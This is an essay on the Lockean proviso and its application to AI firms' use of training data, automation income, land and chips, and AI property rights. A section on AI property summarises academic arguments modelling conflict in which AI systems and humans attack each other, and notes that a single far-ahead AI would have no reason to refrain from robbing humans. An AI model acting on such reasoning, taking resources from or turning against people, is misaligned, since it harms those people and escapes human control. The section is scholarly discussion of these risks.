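# The Lockean Proviso and the Appropriation of Resources by AI Firms and Systems

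## Locke's condition and Nozick's weaker version

The Lockean proviso is a condition on appropriation, which means making an unowned or common thing one's own property without asking everyone else. The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Of Property*, chapter V of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that a person who works on an unowned thing comes to own it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a founding text of modern libertarian philosophy, replaced this with a weaker condition, and much of the present debate starts from Nozick's version.

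Locke applied his condition to acorns, water and farmland, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. AI firms train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and art, automation may move a large share of income to the owners of the machines, and a firm or an AI system that reaches the resources of space first might claim them. In each case one party takes a great deal that others could have used, and those others may have a complaint.

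### Locke's argument

Locke started from the premise that God had given the world to mankind in common, so nobody had a private claim to any part of it. Yet an apple cannot feed anyone until one person has the right to eat it. Many writers of the time explained property by an agreement to divide things up. Locke thought that no such agreement could be necessary, because anyone who needed everyone's consent before eating would have starved despite having plenty of food around him. He concluded that a person must be able to make a common thing private by acting alone.

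Locke held that people come to own unowned things through labour. Each person owns their own body, and therefore the work of that body. Whoever takes a thing out of its natural state mixes their labour with it, a step known as labour-mixing. Since nobody else has a right to the labour, nobody else has a right to the thing that now contains it. Locke argued that acorns become the property of the man who eats them when he picks them up, since nothing he does to them later could make the difference. People likewise own as much land as they till and plant, provided they can use what it produces. The owner need not do the work personally, since Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own.

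Locke also limited the right to appropriate. People may take only as much as they can use before it spoils, and anyone who lets stored fruit rot has taken a share that belonged to others. They must also leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition Locke introduced in the same sentence as the right itself.

Why labour should have this power is unclear. Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, found at least five possible justifications in the chapter: people own their labour, labour creates most of a thing's value, the worker deserves something for the effort, cultivation makes more available to everyone, and people have a right to produce what they need to live. Nozick doubted the first two. Someone who pours a can of their own tomato juice into the sea mixes what they own with what they do not, but surely loses the juice rather than gaining the sea. He also asked whether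 an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars could claim the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and why a worker whose labour adds value should get the entire object and not just the added value. He thought nobody had made a value-added scheme work, and expected any such scheme to fail for the same reasons as the theory of Henry George, the nineteenth-century writer who wanted the community to collect the rent of land. These doubts make the condition about other people more important. Nozick argued that where the supply of a thing is limited, improving it cannot be enough to give someone full ownership.

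### Why Locke thought there was enough

Locke's model case is a man drinking from a river. However much he drinks, the next person has a whole river left, so he has in effect taken nothing. Locke believed that land had once been this plentiful and in some places still was. He wrote that a family planting in some empty inland part of America would not harm anyone, and that the world had enough land for twice its population.

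Locke also reasoned that cultivated land yields more than wild land, and this argument does not depend on empty land. He first put the difference at ten to one and then said it was nearer a hundred to one. At ten to one, a man who encloses ten acres can live as well from them as from a hundred acres of wild common, so by Locke's reckoning he gives ninety acres to mankind.

The two reasons concern different benefits to other people. Empty land leaves them the same chance to become owners. A higher yield leaves more food, but a person who finds every field taken gets some of it only if the owners give it away or want something in exchange. Locke believed both claims and never had to choose between them, but later writers had to, and Nozick chose the second.

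People also already lived on the land Locke treated as "empty". On Widerquist's reading of his theory, a farmer appropriates land by altering it, but a hunter who lives from it without changing it much does not, so most of North America counted as open for the taking. Widerquist notes that several scholars read the spoilage rule as a defence of colonisation, and of enclosure in Britain. Locke was more careful about the commons at home. He wrote that nobody may enclose part of a common there without the other commoners' consent, partly because the law protects the arrangement and partly because the remainder would not be as good to them as the whole had been.

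Money lets people build up large holdings without breaking Locke's spoilage rule, which limits what may perish in someone's hands but not how much they own. A man who trades plums that would rot in a week for nuts that last a year wastes nothing, and if he trades the nuts for a piece of metal, he can keep the metal for life. Once people accept gold for goods, a landowner can farm far more than his family can eat, sell the surplus and store the proceeds without anything spoiling. Locke saw no reason for anyone to enlarge a farm on an island with a hundred families, plenty of land and nothing that could serve as money. Money provides that reason, and he thought that by agreeing to value gold and silver, people had tacitly consented to the unequal holdings that follow. Using money is weak evidence of such consent. Since the spoilage rule no longer limits large fortunes, the only other limit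 in the text is "enough, and as good".

### Waldron's reading

Locke may not have meant the phrase as a limit. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reads it as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for rightful appropriation, so a taking that leaves less than enough and as good may still be rightful. On this reading only waste makes a taking wrong, although people in desperate need keep a right to use what others own.

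Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, finds this reading compelling and gives three arguments for it. First, the words "at least where" most naturally introduce a sufficient condition, as in "you may park here, at least on Sundays". Second, four paragraphs after that phrase, Locke asks how much a person may take as if the question were new, and he answers with the spoilage rule alone. Third, a strict duty to leave enough for others could require a person to give up their own survival in a time of scarcity, whereas Locke put each person's duty to preserve themselves first. Layman adds John Sanders's point that if future generations count among the "others", nobody may ever take more than a tiny amount of land.

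Few scholars have accepted Waldron's view. Locke said that the early takers gave nobody reason to complain *because* so much remained, which suggests that later takers might give people reason to complain. Matthew Kramer also disputes that leaving enough is sufficient, using an example that Widerquist reports. A hunter shoots a rhinoceros and leaves one for everybody else who would like to shoot one. A person who holds rhinos sacred and wants them all alive has enough, and as good, left to shoot, but may still feel injured by the killing. The condition is sufficient only if nobody has an interest in keeping the whole stock common.

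Layman's own view lies between the two camps. Locke thought that the law of nature aims to preserve everyone, and Layman argues that this preservation includes freedom from other people's arbitrary power as well as food and shelter. After money and large estates arrive, most people eat better than before, but they depend on the will of landowners. This outcome is wrong even though no individual taking violated anyone's rights, so people acquire a duty to set up a government that can correct it.

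Widerquist argues more bluntly that if Locke did not intend the phrase as a condition, perhaps he should have, because a justification of property without one is weak. Most later writers have treated the condition as necessary, whatever Locke intended.

### The regress and Nozick's repair

Nozick set out an argument that if the proviso is a necessary condition for appropriation and it fails now that land is scarce, it can never have held. This conflicts with the common view that it held in Locke's day and fails only now.

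If supplies are finite and property is permanent, the strict condition forbids all appropriation. Z is the first person who finds too little left to appropriate. Y, the last person to appropriate something, deprived Z of a liberty Z had before. This made Z worse off and broke the condition, so Y had no right to take. But then X, who took just before Y, left Y unable to appropriate rightfully. That made Y worse off, so X had no right to take either. The same reasoning applies to W, who came before X, and to everyone earlier, back to A, the first person to appropriate anything.

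Nozick distinguished two losses that appropriation can cause. Other people may lose the chance to appropriate the thing themselves, or they may lose the use of something they used to use freely. The strict condition counts both losses, and the weaker one counts only the loss of use. Under the weaker condition the regress stops at its first step, because Z, who can no longer become an owner, may still have things to use as before, and in that case Y has done nothing wrong. Nozick conceded that Locke may have meant the strict condition, but adopted the weaker one for his own theory. In his version, a person does not acquire a permanent property right in an unowned thing if this worsens the position of those who may no longer use it. Someone whose appropriation would otherwise break this rule can still go ahead by compensating the others so that they are no worse off.

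This does not settle the matter for a world in which every useful thing has an owner and nothing remains open to use. Here Nozick relied on the benefits of the system of private property, much as Locke had relied on the yield of enclosed fields. Private owners put resources to productive use, try out ideas without persuading a committee, save some resources for future markets, and give people whom one employer dislikes other employers to work for. Nozick cited these benefits to show that people without property are no worse off on balance, not that private property produces the greatest total welfare.

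Whether an appropriation leaves people worse off depends on what their situation is compared with, which philosophers call the baseline. The baseline usually ascribed to Nozick is a world in which the thing had stayed open for everyone to use. Nozick himself said that the question of the baseline needed more investigation than he could give it, and suggested finding out how much income comes from land and raw materials in their natural state rather than from human effort. He cited David Friedman's suggestion of 5 percent of US national income as an upper limit. If the share is that small, the choice of baseline matters little, but it would matter a great deal if a few owners came to draw most income from things they merely got to first.

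### Waterholes, medicines and later sales

Under Nozick's weaker condition, a traveller who reaches the only waterhole in a desert may not appropriate it and charge what he likes, since those who arrive after him could otherwise have drunk there freely. The same limit applies to a man who owns one of many waterholes if all the others dry up. Nozick held that this man's property right shrinks even though he did nothing wrong, but added in a footnote that the case would be different if his waterhole survived because of precautions he had taken. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

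The condition also applies to later sales. If nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water, nobody may appropriate some and buy the rest, even if every seller had a valid title. Nozick called this the proviso's "historical shadow" on every title. He thought such cases would almost never arise, because the more a buyer acquires, the more the rest costs. The exceptions he imagined were secret bids to all the owners at once and a natural disaster that destroys every supply but one.

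Nozick contrasts the waterhole with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. People may die without the drug, but the researcher has not broken the condition, because the chemicals remain as easy to get as before and the drug would not exist without him. Someone who buys his whole supply does not break it either. The condition therefore forbids depriving others of what they would otherwise have had, but it does not forbid owning all of something they need to survive.

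Whether an appropriation leaves others worse off can change over time. Suppose someone finds a natural substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes all of it. At first nobody loses anything, since nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have, and the finder's exclusive right begins to leave others worse off. Nozick applied the same reasoning to patents. He thought they should expire after roughly the time that independent discovery would have taken, and that people who invent the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it.

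Nozick did not expect the condition to restrain a free market much. The baseline is so low compared with what a society with private property produces that he thought people would fall below it only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. He saw this as a point in the market's favor, but it can equally be an objection to the baseline. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian, which is sympathetic to Nozick, describes a misanthropic inventor who owns a device that could destroy an approaching asteroid and refuses to lend it. Without private property the device might never have existed, so people are no worse off than the baseline when the inventor withholds it. The blog proposes dropping the comparison in such cases and giving every owner a duty to respect other people's equal right to preserve themselves. This gives the result most readers will want, but it relies on a different principle. The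 duty covers only clear and immediate threats of death or serious injury, and those who use the property would have to pay for it in full.

### Cohen's objection

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known attack on Nozick's baseline in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), and at greater length in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986). He granted for the sake of argument that people own themselves, and asked how unequal ownership of the world could follow from that.

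He imagined two people, A and B, who both live off land that neither owns. Suppose, for illustration, that each harvests 10 bushels a year while the land stays open. Then A fences all of it, organises the work better and hires B for 11 bushels, keeping 25. B is one bushel better off, so Nozick's condition allows the fence. But if B had fenced the land and organised the work just as well, B would now have 25 bushels and A would have 11. Or the two could have owned the land jointly and split the 36 bushels by agreement. Nozick's condition compares B's position only with open land, not with arrangements in which B is an owner. It would still allow A's fence if B were the better farmer and A had merely fenced the land first. It also leaves out the fact that B now works under A's orders.

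Cohen concluded that no fair version of the condition can be met. A fair version must compare the appropriation with every reasonable alternative, because leaving one out would be arbitrary, and someone would always have been better off under one of those alternatives.

Some libertarians have answered by giving up the condition altogether. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* accepts that Nozick's proviso is impossible to satisfy and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that appropriation needs no proviso. It argues that Cohen confuses a right not to suffer interference with a right to receive something. But a fence does interfere with anyone who used to walk across the field. A reviewer at Mises Wire quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, for whom the pioneer is the one who first brings unused things into production, while the rest of mankind never used or controlled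 the land. That is a good answer when the pioneer did something that others were not doing, but in Cohen's example B was already farming the land. Mack (2002), in *Self-Ownership, Marxism, and Egalitarianism*, keeps a proviso but revises it in defence of self-ownership.

The strongest reply, I would have said, needs no revision at all, since it comes out of Nozick's own regress.

If B's lost chance to be the owner counts against A, then A's lost chance would have counted against B. Neither may then enclose the land, and both stay at 10 bushels when A could have had 25 and B 11. A rule that keeps B poorer to protect B's chances is hard to defend on B's behalf. This reply shows that somebody should be free to enclose the land, but not that the encloser may keep 15 of the 16 extra bushels, so Cohen's objection to that division still stands. Left-libertarians, who hold that people own themselves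 but that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way, base their theories on this objection.

Changing the baseline can also turn the proviso against private property. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* (Spafford 2023) supposes that everyone respects the taker's claims, and compares each person's position with their position in the nearest possible world where the taker never existed. A private owner may benefit nearly everybody by saving a fishpond from overfishing. But someone who wants fish only this month and will be gone later loses by it, and for Spafford her loss is enough to defeat the claim. Owners can also waive some of their rights and enforce only those that harm others, so Spafford requires the condition to hold for every combination of rights they might enforce. Hardly any claim to a natural resource meets that requirement. Nozick also asks whether a taking leaves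 others worse off, but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about who may own natural resources.

### Three questions for every case

Locke and Nozick differ on what an appropriator must leave for others. In Locke's example, a person who drinks from a river leaves others plenty of the same water. Nozick accepts compensation, so a wage can make up for the loss of access to a field. On Layman's reading, Locke would also require that people keep their independence, and *As Good As 'Enough and As Good'* (van der Vossen 2020) also bases the condition on freedom. If a person lives on a comfortable allowance from a single owner, the arrangement meets Nozick's condition but may fail Layman's and van der Vossen's.

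Whether an appropriation leaves others worse off depends on the baseline for comparison. The candidates so far are a world where the resource stayed open to use, a world without the taker, and a world where the others had become its owners, individually or jointly. David Gauthier, who made the proviso part of a theory of bargaining, also uses the chosen baseline as the point from which the parties start to negotiate.

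The proviso also leaves open whose losses count, since a taking can leave people better off on average while some of them lose. Nozick thought that compensation for the coming of civilisation was due only to those for whom it was a net loss, if there were any, which at least requires assessing people individually. Future generations may also count, as may people who used a thing without ever claiming to own it, like the hunters on Locke's vacant land.

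## Training data: whose labour counts and what is left for others

AI firms train their models on text and images made by millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) describes one widely used collection, LAION-5B, which pairs nearly five billion images with descriptions. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) cites a legal filing in which OpenAI stated that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Williams estimates that creators will receive a few billion dollars, mostly from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors, while AI firms hope for revenues in the trillions.

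Creators could make two complaints under Locke's theory. AI firms may have taken something the creators already owned, or they may have drawn on a common stock and left too little for others. Because an owned work is not part of the common stock, which complaint applies depends on who owned what before training began.

### Authors, engineers and users

An author has the most obvious claim under labour-mixing. She makes a picture out of things nobody owns, such as old stories and drawing techniques, and so the picture becomes hers. Engineers also labour when they turn billions of such works into a new model, as do users when they customise it. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, uses Locke's passage on labour to argue that as people fit AI tools to their values, goals and files, the tools become more like their own property.

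Frazier directs this claim at governments that want to restrict AI. But if it holds against a government, it should also hold against a firm that withdraws a model a user has spent a year adapting. Nozick's example of the can of tomato juice is a problem for both uses of the argument, because a user who adds some instructions and files to an enormous model seems to own only the instructions and files.

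Whose labour counts, the authors' or the engineers', depends on whether the works were still common when the engineers began using them. Labour gives no title to what someone else already owns. Goetze compares the AI developer to a baker who works to make a cake from stolen grain but does not own the cake.

An estimate by Kandpal and Raffel implies that training text would be the largest cost of building a major model if firms had to pay for it. Williams concludes that the work inside the firms is incidental by comparison. That conclusion goes too far, because the cost of producing something is a poor measure of what it contributes. Williams also notes that the firms all reuse the same public collections. If so, those collections cannot be the reason some firms' models are better than others.

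### The charge of theft

Artists who protest against image generators often call them theft. Goetze asks what this could mean and concludes that the developers steal labour, because they take the products of artists' work and build on them without consent or payment. The developers do not take physical artworks, and it is uncommon for a generator to reproduce a training image almost exactly. Generators imitate style much more often, but human beginners do this too. Users of Stable Diffusion, for example, found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski to a prompt produced high-quality fantasy scenes.

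This argument seems to imply that nearly all art is theft, since every artist learns without permission from pictures that other artists still own. Goetze answers that artists share pictures on the understanding that other people will learn from them, but that this understanding doesn't cover copying billions of pictures to build a model. People who post personal news for their friends on Facebook have a similar complaint when the company uses it to target advertisements.

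The answer is convincing for pictures that artists posted before they knew about AI training, but weaker for pictures they post now, since they know what may happen. Goetze could reply that posting is poor evidence of consent when an artist cannot find work without it. In either case, the wrong is breaking an understanding about how people may use the work, and labour-mixing explains only why the artist has a say in that use.

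A charge of theft also needs a property right that the taker violates, and copyright may not be enough, because models mostly store statistical patterns, not copies. Bozenhard (2026) explains the difficulty in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*: creators need a right to refuse AI training that does not also let them refuse human learning.

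Bozenhard examines two proposals by James McIntyre. The first gives creators a broad right, similar to a patent, which human learners may override because they have freedom of thought and AI models do not. McIntyre doubts that creators have such a broad right. His second proposal is that website owners may forbid programs that collect training data while still admitting human visitors, just as art galleries may forbid photography. Bozenhard objects that this protects the website owner rather than the artist. Few artists can bargain with a large platform, and Meta trains its own models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007.

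Bozenhard argues instead that human creators are responsible for how they use other people's work. One can praise James Joyce for his use of Homer or ask a plagiarist for reasons, but one cannot do either with a model. This difference is real, but the people who choose the training data can also give reasons. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread over too many people, but that would not mean that nobody is responsible. He also leaves open what property right would follow.

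### The proviso as a limit on authors

Authors are appropriators too, since they take from a common culture and then exclude others from the result. *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (Gordon 1993) argues that the proviso therefore limits authors' rights.

Gordon thinks that authors have a natural claim. If someone has gathered apples and left plenty on the trees, a stranger who takes her pile only wants to save himself the work, and a commercial copyist may do the same wrong. But the author's claim depends on a duty not to harm people, so it gives way when enforcing it would harm others by reducing what they can do with the common culture. The test is whether excluding people from the work leaves them worse off, in their use of that culture, than if the work had never existed.

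Gordon argues that a new work can fail this test, even though it takes nothing away, because it can change the world around it. Suppose an inventor's health-giving enzyme goes into the drinking water, and some people who drink it can then no longer digest ordinary food without it. Food and the enzyme's ingredients are as plentiful as before, but these people will starve unless they are allowed to make the enzyme. Similarly, once a society has adopted Arabic numerals, a mathematician who is allowed to use only Roman ones can contribute very little, although nobody has taken the Roman ones away. Nozick's medical researcher could refuse to sell a drug because the chemicals remained available to everyone, but Gordon's enzyme example shows that leaving the ingredients available is not always enough.

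The test seems to let any one author refuse to have their work used for AI training, but it might not let all authors refuse together. A firm barred from training on one novel is no worse off than if nobody had written it. But if every living author refuses, the firm is left with only texts old enough to be out of copyright, and its model will be of little use to people who think and speak in newer terms. The firm is then in roughly the mathematician's position.

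Gordon would resolve such conflicts by letting the author charge for a use but not forbid it. Suppose the invention of the symphony made every composer $100 richer. The inventor could not forbid symphonies, but could charge each composer up to $100 and leave nobody worse off. This works only where the user's gain is in money, and nothing similar could compensate a painter or critic who is forbidden to respond to their own culture.

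This distinguishes human learning from AI training better than Bozenhard's proposal does. Learners and artists need a freedom that payment cannot replace, while a firm that sells access to a model wants revenue and can pay out of it. In practice, it is difficult to work out how much of the revenue comes from any one work. Gordon thought this was hard enough for a single film and its screenplay. A model draws on billions of works, which is one reason some people prefer a general tax on training data.

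### Lost income

Goetze accepts that the proviso does not apply directly, since copying a picture or other work does not stop anyone else from using it. The firm has therefore taken nothing from others by the standard of Locke's river example.

But artists can still lose customers, and Rutkowski and others report less interest in their commissioned work since generators became able to imitate it. Goetze argues that generators fail to leave "enough and as good" by "suffocating the competition". A human artist works slowly from a few reference pictures, whereas a generator draws on its whole training set and produces images very fast. To explain why this is unjust, Goetze turns to John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit those who have least.

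Nozick explicitly excluded this kind of loss. If I take unowned materials, make what you sell and compete with you, I worsen your position, but I do not break his condition. Otherwise the first potter in a village could stop a second from setting up. The exclusion is less persuasive when the competitor built the product from the seller's own work, but then the complaint again depends on who owned the work. The outcome may still be wrong under Rawls's principle. Goetze says this would be so even if the firm had paid for every picture, which makes the principle different from Locke's.

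US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, the exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The first appellate ruling on the question, in September 2026, went against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to develop a rival search tool (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool was not generative and competed with the original more directly than the models in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so those suits may end differently.

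### Paying creators

Since Nozick accepts compensation, payment for training data looks like the natural remedy. However, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* that such payment can increase displacement by AI.

They model a platform that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, along with pictures from an AI system it trains on the creators' work. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Buyers have different tastes, and only the AI can match each taste exactly. Creators receive a share of their own sales, pay a cost to stay on the platform, and take their training data with them if they leave. The AI earns nothing without that data.

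A platform that pays nothing for data has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that she stays. If it must share AI revenue with her, she stays even when she sells nothing, so the platform can raise the price of human-made pictures and move buyers to the AI, where it charges them the full amount a picture is worth to them.

The table illustrates the model with numbers that fit its equations. There are 1,000 buyers. A perfectly matched picture is worth $6 from the weaker creator and $8 from the better one, and an AI picture is worth $7 to every buyer. Creators receive half the revenue, and the weaker creator needs $400 to stay.

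| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $4.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 200 | 0 |
| Better creator's sales | 400 | 50 |
| AI sales | 400 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $400 | about $1,660 |
| Platform's income | $4,000 | about $3,510 |

The AI in the second column is no better or cheaper, yet it replaces the weaker creator entirely. Both creators earn more, while buyers and the platform do worse. Luo and colleagues find that the displacement persists if prompting the AI takes moderate effort, but that buyers may return to human creators if it takes a lot. If payments depend on how much each creator's data improves the AI, a displaced creator who contributes little may leave after all.

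The result depends on the creators' power to withdraw their data. They may have that power over a stock-photo site that keeps needing new pictures. A firm that has already copied the open web faces no such threat, so it has no reason to protect creators' sales, even if it pays them nothing. Where the model does apply, the arrangement easily meets Nozick's standard for the weaker creator, because she ends up with more money. But she loses her buyers, and if she became an artist to have an audience, she may not think the payment makes up for that.

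### The shared sources and the finished model

The proviso more naturally covers harm to the common stock itself. Williams compares AI with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners turned shared fields into private property. Williams admits that the mechanics differ, because AI firms build something new and, in a narrow sense, leave the existing commons untouched.

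But science, Wikipedia and open-source software also depend on people who check contributions, often without pay, and AI has made poor contributions very easy to produce. Williams reports that open-source projects receive large amounts of worthless code, that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models, and that more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles appeared in 2025. An encyclopedia can get worse without losing any text if its editors spend their time removing bad contributions. Locke objected to enclosing English commons partly for a similar reason.

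This is the best argument that AI firms break the proviso, but it has two weaknesses. First, the people who post the junk are mostly users, so the harm comes from the sale of the tools and would occur even if the firms had paid for all their data. Second, AI also adds to the commons, including many new mathematical results. Williams discounts these additions because the firms, unlike most scholars, want to make fortunes, but a seller's motive does not determine whether other people are worse off. That depends on whether the additions outweigh the damage, which probably varies from one commons to another.

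Even when a firm has exclusive control of its finished model, the text remains available, so in principle anyone may train a rival. In practice, a rival also needs computing power and data. Frazier worries about both, and applies Locke's spoilage rule to film studios that use copyright to keep material out of training and to firms that accumulate scarce chips. The rule fits the chips badly because, as Frazier concedes, their owners will almost certainly use them. He does better to ask whether researchers and others can still get enough, which is the proviso's test.

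Gordon's enzyme example may apply here too. If schools, courts and employers reorganise their work around a few models, a person without access to one could be worse off than if nobody had built them. The firms that built them would then owe that person access, at least at a limited price, even if they had acquired their training data fairly.

### The AI system's own work

Nobody in this dispute has yet claimed property on behalf of the AI system, although it does more and more of the work. In section 28 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property, along with the grass his horse had bitten and the ore he had dug himself. By this rule, an AI system's work belongs to its owner, whether the system is more like the servant or the horse.

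Unlike the horse, the servant owns his labour to begin with. Locke explained later in the book that a free man becomes a servant by selling his service for wages. An AI system that somebody owns has no labour of its own to sell. It would first have to own itself, and the labour-mixing argument cannot establish that it does, because self-ownership is one of its premises.

Crediting AI systems' labour to their owner also removes a practical limit on appropriation. One farmer can till only so much land, but the owner of a million AI systems could claim a vast amount through their labour. The proviso would then be almost the only limit on how much he could appropriate.

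Some writers want AI systems to hold property themselves, for reasons unrelated to labour. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a possible conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its opponent gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

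A right not to be switched off would not reliably prevent this, because the burden would fall entirely on humans and AI systems would doubt that humans meant to respect it. Salib and Goldstein propose rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. These rights allow humans and AI systems to make many small trades that benefit both, and the prospect of more trade makes peace worth more than an attack. Corporations already have such rights, and the argument does not require AI systems to be conscious.

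In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property would hesitate to rob humans, even if humans had no labour worth buying, because the theft would make everyone's property less secure. He gives the example of the other 49 US states, which could overpower Alaska and divide its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but then every state would fear being next. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he limits the proposal to future systems with lasting goals. These systems could earn wages and own land or shares, and humans would no longer own them.

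The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could rob only those who produce nothing, so productive systems would have no reason to worry. Assadi answered that each system can expect newer ones to make it obsolete, so it would not want to set that precedent. This argument works only if there are many AI systems and they expect to be overtaken. Assadi accepts that a single system far ahead of everyone else would have no such reason to hold back.

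Both proposals explain why an AI system might respect what humans already own, but neither includes a proviso that would limit how much the system may acquire or require it to leave anything for people who own nothing.

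## The profits of automation: compensation, rent and shared ownership

People who live on wages may lose a great deal to AI even if no firm ever trained a model on anything they wrote. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year until AI systems take over most of her work, and the best job she can then find pays $25,000. Suppose also that she would have lived on the equivalent of $2,000 in a world without private property, and would have $60,000 if everyone owned the AI systems jointly. Whether the owners of the AI systems have wronged her depends on which of the other three incomes is the baseline for judging her $25,000.

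| Baseline | Her income there | Her loss at $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No private property (Nozick) | $2,000 | None |
| Her own position before AI | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| A world without one of several AI firms | About $25,000 | About zero |
| A world without any AI firms | About $40,000 | About $15,000 |
| Joint ownership of the AI systems (Cohen) | $60,000 | $35,000 |

The clerk has no complaint under Nozick's baseline, and she would have none even if her income fell to $3,000. If the baseline is instead her position before AI, she has suffered a loss, but that standard would also prohibit the tractor and almost every other machine that has cost someone a wage.

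Under Spafford's comparison with a world without the taker, if five firms sell similar systems, no single firm has cost the clerk anything, because the other four would have replaced her anyway. Yet together they have cost her $15,000. Her loss is largest when the baseline is joint ownership, but by that baseline her colleague who kept his job at $40,000 has lost too. Joint ownership supports people's claim to share in the profits whether or not AI displaced them.

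### Nye's argument from libertarian premises

Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that even strict libertarians must help workers like the clerk. He was writing about the automation of the previous forty years. He cites figures in which the average US hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, fell from $23.68 in 1973 to $22.65 in 2018.

Libertarians hold that people may keep what they acquired justly, which implies that they must give back anything they did not acquire justly. Nye imagines an orphan named Barbara. A thief stole her inheritance and put it in his unsuspecting son's trust fund. The son did nothing wrong, but he should not keep the money while Barbara dies in poverty. Nye thinks many poor workers are in Barbara's position, because their ancestors were slaves or lost their land to enclosure or conquest. He adds that governments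 funded much AI research with taxes, which a strict libertarian regards as theft from the workers who paid them.

Nobody can trace all these debts. Nye replies that raising the incomes of the poor would probably correct more injustice than it caused. That may be right, but the size of the debt then depends on history and has little to do with AI firms' earnings.

Nye's argument from the proviso is more relevant. He imagines five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island. Bill lands first, fences all of it and lets the others ashore only if they become his slaves. To rule this out, Nye proposes a "Sufficiency Proviso": people who can easily help others escape destitution must do so if their own holdings trace back to an acquisition that left those others without the resources they needed. If destitution begins at $15,000, a clerk on $25,000 can claim nothing, and someone on $10,000 can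 claim $5,000. The rule guarantees a minimum income but not a share of the profits.

### Losing customers and losing resources

A libertarian can answer that AI firms have not done what Bill did when he fenced the only land. A firm that sells clerical software has not enclosed any resource, and the clerk keeps all her skills. She has lost customers to a competitor, a kind of loss that Nozick excluded from the proviso. Some critics say that automation encloses people's ability to earn a living by thinking. The libertarian can reply that enclosure stops people from using a resource, whereas AI only lowers the price of what the clerk sells.

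I think this defends the firm well, but not the whole system of property. Locke thought a man without land could farm some vacant place. Today nearly every habitable acre has an owner, so the clerk must find an employer or depend on other people's help. Losing a job is dangerous partly because other people took the land long ago. Nye's proviso may then apply after all, but the duty falls on everyone who holds scarce natural resources, including landlords who have no part in automation.

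AI firms also hold some of these resources. They usually buy the chips, land and electricity they need from existing owners. Buying is not appropriation, but the buyer takes over any duty that came with the title. Nozick also applied his condition to anyone who buys up a whole supply. A firm may therefore fail to leave enough for others if it buys the only site near a large power line, but not if it buys one of a hundred suitable sites.

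### George's law of rent

Henry George's theory offers a way to measure what such owners owe. In *Progress and Poverty*, George (1879) adopted a law that economists usually credit to David Ricardo. Under this law, the rent of a site is the difference between what it yields and what the same effort would yield on the poorest land in use, which people can normally have for nothing.

Suppose a site yields 100 and the best free site yields 20 for the same effort. A worker will not accept less than 20, because she could get that on the free site. If many workers want the better site, none of them can insist on much more than 20. The owner can therefore charge 80 in rent. If another site that yielded 100 were free, nobody would pay for the first one.

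Rent in this sense is payment for the natural resource alone. If the owner drains the site and the yield rises from 100 to 130, the extra 30 is a return on his work.

Forrester's *Locke and George on Original Acquisition* uses the law of rent to interpret Locke's proviso. An owner can't charge rent while equally good land is still free, so a positive rent shows that the owner has not left "as good" for others. Forrester rejects Locke's view that land could be valuable while enough and as good remained, arguing that land has a price only when it is scarce.

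He concludes that the proviso determines how much an owner must pay, not whether he may own the site. The owner in the example would owe the community 80 a year and keep the 30. This avoids the regress that Nozick described, because the last person to take good land owes compensation but does not lose the land.

Forrester also applies one of Nozick's arguments to rent. Nozick held that taxing away the earnings from five hours of work is like forcing someone to work for five hours. A landowner who takes five hours' earnings in return for access to something nobody made does much the same, so Forrester infers that rent is forced labour if taxation is.

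A follower of Nozick need not accept this. A positive rent means that people can no longer use the site for free, but they may still live better as tenants than they would in a world without private land. Forrester also needs the premise that people have a right to use natural resources without an owner's permission. He takes it from George, who imagined a hundred men on an island they cannot leave. If one of them owns all the land, he can order the others into the sea, so he has as much power over them as if he owned them.

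### Land, chips and models

The law of rent applies directly to the land under a data centre. A field beside a large substation may sell for far more than a similar field elsewhere, though its owner did nothing to cause the difference. A grid connection also earns rent while capacity is short, but part of that rent may last only until the utility builds more lines.

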